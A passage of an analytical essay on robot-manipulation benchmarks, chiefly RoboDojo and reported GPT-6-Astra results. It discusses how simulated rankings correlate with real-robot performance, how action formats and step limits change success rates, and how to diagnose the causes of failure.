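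RoboDojo simulates the ARX X5, one of the three real robots. If accurate simulation of this robot produced the agreement, the simulated ranking should match the real ARX X5 best. It matches the Piper best instead, where its correlation with the models' partial-credit scores is 0.81, compared with 0.69 on the ARX X5 and 0.55 on the Piper X. With eight models, these differences may well be chance, but they give no sign that simulating the same robot helped.

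A more general explanation is that strong models tend to do better than weak ones on almost any test of handling objects, so two tests can agree even if they don't closely resemble each other. To find out what realism contributes, researchers could rank the same eight models with a much cruder simulator. If that ranking predicted the real results about as well, realistic physics could not explain much of the correlation.

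Even when the rankings agree, a real test can reveal problems that a simulated success rate doesn't show. On the real robots, the DM0 policy often produced unstable movements that an operator had to watch closely or interrupt. Chen and colleagues point out that in simulation, such movements may only lower the score.

### Do RoboDojo's task groups identify causes?

The names of the five groups, which Chen and colleagues present as a way to diagnose weaknesses, don't always match the reason for failure. In one precision task, the robot has to pass a key from one hand to the other and insert it. After a failed handover, many policies carried on with the insertion anyway. A more accurate arm would not fix that, because the policies hadn't checked whether they were ready for the next step.

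The memory tasks have a similar problem. EventVLA, a model that stores important earlier observations, completed only 4.8% of these tasks, compared with 12.1% for HyVLA. According to Chen and colleagues, many of EventVLA's failures came from mishandling objects or carrying out the wrong step, not from a complete lack of remembered information.

The generalisation tasks provide a better comparison. Each has 25 episodes in a standard scene and 25 with changed backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects. In the standard scenes, HyVLA and a model called Spatial Forcing had almost the same partial-credit scores, 22.0 and 21.3 out of 100. In the changed scenes, HyVLA's score fell to 1.6 and Spatial Forcing's to 7.0. Changing the background, lighting, clutter and objects one at a time would show which of them lowers scores the most.

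### One benchmark, many scores

A model's score on RoboDojo also depends heavily on how researchers connect it to the robot. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested GPT-6-Astra on the simulated tasks in several set-ups, some of them together with π0.5:

| Set-up | Success |
|---|---|
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out | 5.8% |
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| Astra commands joint angles | 9.7% |
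| Astra commands gripper poses | 15.6% |
| Astra commands directions and distances | 18.1% |
| Astra reviews π0.5's movements, four at a time | 25.8% |
| Astra commands the robot after studying demonstrations | 29.7% |
| Astra studies demonstrations and reviews π0.5's movements | 54.2% |

The three tests of action formats used the same model, tasks and simulated physics. Joint angles probably did worst because the model has to work out how seven or so joints move a hand, while a gripper pose directly specifies where the hand should go. A laboratory that tested only joint angles could easily have attributed the extra failures to poor planning or vision.

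The evidence for which format is best is weaker. By the earlier sample-size formula, distinguishing 9.7% from 15.6% takes about 500 episodes per format, but distinguishing 15.6% from 18.1% takes about 3,500, more than the 2,100 in a full RoboDojo evaluation.

The tests with π0.5 suggest that its weakness lies more in its movements than in its subgoals. When Astra only chose the subgoals, success was no higher than for π0.5 alone. When Astra could accept, change or reject the proposed movements, success rose to 25.8%. Some of this gain may come from Astra taking over, since it reached 15.6% without π0.5. Recording how often Astra changed a movement, and by how much, would help separate the effect of correcting π0.5 from that of replacing it.

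### Ten times as many steps

The step limit had an even larger effect. Chen and colleagues set each task's limit at 1.2 times the 90th-percentile length of its demonstrations, or 1.5 times for short scripted tasks. This allows 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement, which is reasonable for a policy that copies demonstrations but can cut off an agent that makes a mistake, notices it and tries again.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that success roughly tripled, to 81.9%, after GPT-6-Astra studied demonstrations and the limit on each episode was raised tenfold. The model completed about three quarters of the episodes it had not finished within the standard limit, and the precision tasks gained most. Astra often achieved the necessary precision after several corrections, so someone who saw only the standard score might have wrongly concluded that it lacked that precision.

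Each extended run continues the same episode from the point where the standard limit would have ended it, so the two scores differ only in the time allowed. Extending the limit also helped to identify failures with other causes. On LHPR-VLN, a benchmark of long navigation tasks, allowing ten times as many steps brought only a modest gain. Agents there could lose track of their plan and wander, which extra time doesn't fix.

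Some of the remaining failures on RoboDojo had little to do with time either. In one episode, a cup tipped over and spilled its liquid, so pouring more carefully afterwards couldn't complete the task. In another, Astra treated the overlap between a mug's handle and a peg in the camera image as evidence that the mug was hanging there, but the mug ended up on the table. In a third, the model put headphones on their stand, then pulled them off while adjusting an earcup.

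Whether the standard or the extended score is more realistic depends on how long a user would wait. The simulator pauses while Astra thinks. An episode averages 55 minutes of computation within the standard limit, and takes more than three hours on average with the extended limit. A person waiting for a robot to hang up a mug would count most of these successes as failures. The standard limit excludes this delay because it counts only the robot's movements.

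### Failures on real robots

Tests on real robots avoid simulator errors, but their failures can be just as hard to explain. The team tested GPT-6-Astra on eight robots without demonstrations, usually allowing an hour per trial. The model succeeded in 17 of 18 trials with rigid objects but in none of 11 with plugs, which suggests that it has difficulty with precise contact. RoboDojo's real-robot tasks include plugging in a charger, which the ten policies failed in all 100 trials, earning no partial credit.

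These zeros could still have several causes. In two of the three plug trials on one robot arm, the arm's safety system reported a collision at a joint and stopped the robot. Astra can't recover from such a fault, so these trials ended whether or not the model could have corrected its aim. In simulation, the model might have had many more attempts.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also describes a failure that seems to come from the camera's position. A single-arm robot failed to put a flower into a vase. It held the stem from above, and its wrist camera couldn't see the vase's opening. On a two-arm robot, Astra moved the free arm until its camera could see the opening, then inserted the flower. The robots differed in other ways and these are single attempts, so covering the free arm's camera would be a better test. But the explanation is plausible, and it would apply equally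 to a simulated robot with the same cameras.

In another case, Astra failed all three attempts to grasp an object with a pair of robot hands, but succeeded in all three when it could use grasps a person had written in advance. Three trials of each kind are very few, but the result suggests that the model mainly lacked a workable way to control the fingers. This evidence came from supplying a missing part, as Min and colleagues did with FILM, rather than from testing on real hardware alone.

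Extra steps are also much less useful on real robots, because repeated attempts can overheat the hardware. One finger joint reached 62 °C after repeated grasps, which interrupted the attempt. On another robot, an overheated torso motor ended both attempts to collect flowers. Astra's tripled success on RoboDojo was achieved without this limit on retries, so it may greatly overstate the benefit of a longer time limit in a real home.

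### Why long household chores are harder to validate

The case for realism depends on realistic benchmarks predicting results in a home. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* warns that researchers have so far shown this only for short tabletop tasks, including a few with soft objects, and not for long household activities. It cites SIMPLER and the newer project PolaRiS as evidence for the short tasks.

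The same warning applies to modelling errors, which a program that reads the simulator's state can't distinguish from the agent's behaviour. These errors can cause failures, as in RoboTwin, or apparent successes, as when a badly modelled hinge lets an agent open a door that would stay shut in reality. They are more likely to occur during a long chore. They can also cancel out in the total, as RoboTwin's physics and checker errors partly did, so a correct average doesn't prove that the events were simulated correctly.

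Validating simulated scores for long chores would take far more work than RoboDojo's real tests. An episode in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge may last almost nine minutes on average, so running its 1,000 episodes on a real robot would take about 150 hours, not counting the time to clean the kitchen and put the food back between attempts. Researchers would have to repeat this for several policies, because a correlation needs more than one. The trial of BEHAVIOR-1K in a real apartment used a single trained policy, so it could reveal a sim-to-real gap but not whether the simulator ranks policies correctly.

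A smaller study could still provide useful evidence. Researchers could rebuild one real home in the simulator and test policies ranging from weak to strong on five or six chores. Some of the policies should be similar in strength, because RoboDojo's correlation was weakest among the models that were hardest to tell apart. GPT-6-Astra is a natural candidate because it succeeded in fourteen BEHAVIOR chores, although it would have to use a real depth camera instead of the near-perfect depth images it received in simulation.

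### Predicting failure and explaining it

A simulator can predict an agent's real score perfectly without showing why the agent fails. Agents A and B from the introduction both finish 36% of their chores, but they fail the rest for different reasons. If a simulator gave both agents the same 36% they would score in a real home, its predictions would be correct, but their developers still wouldn't know what to improve. Testing in a real home has the same limitation, so making a simulator more realistic can't remove it.

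A simulator can also help diagnose failures without being physically realistic. ALFWorld helped show how much of BUTLER's failure came from perception and movement, but its text games can't predict whether a robot will drop a plate. Simple physics can even be better for training a robot, as it was for Spot, without making the scores easier to explain.

A benchmark designer therefore has to test the two properties separately. Correlation with real-robot results is the right check on a ranking. To check an explanation of a failure, the designer needs to change one part at a time, as with Astra's step limit, and see whether the same change helps on a real robot. A simulated failure is useful for improving a real robot only if the real robot fails for the same reason. Shen and colleagues came close to checking this when they compared failed routes in iGibson and a real apartment. RoboDojo could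 support a similar comparison if its developers built matching simulated and real versions of a few tasks and recorded the step at which each policy failed in both.
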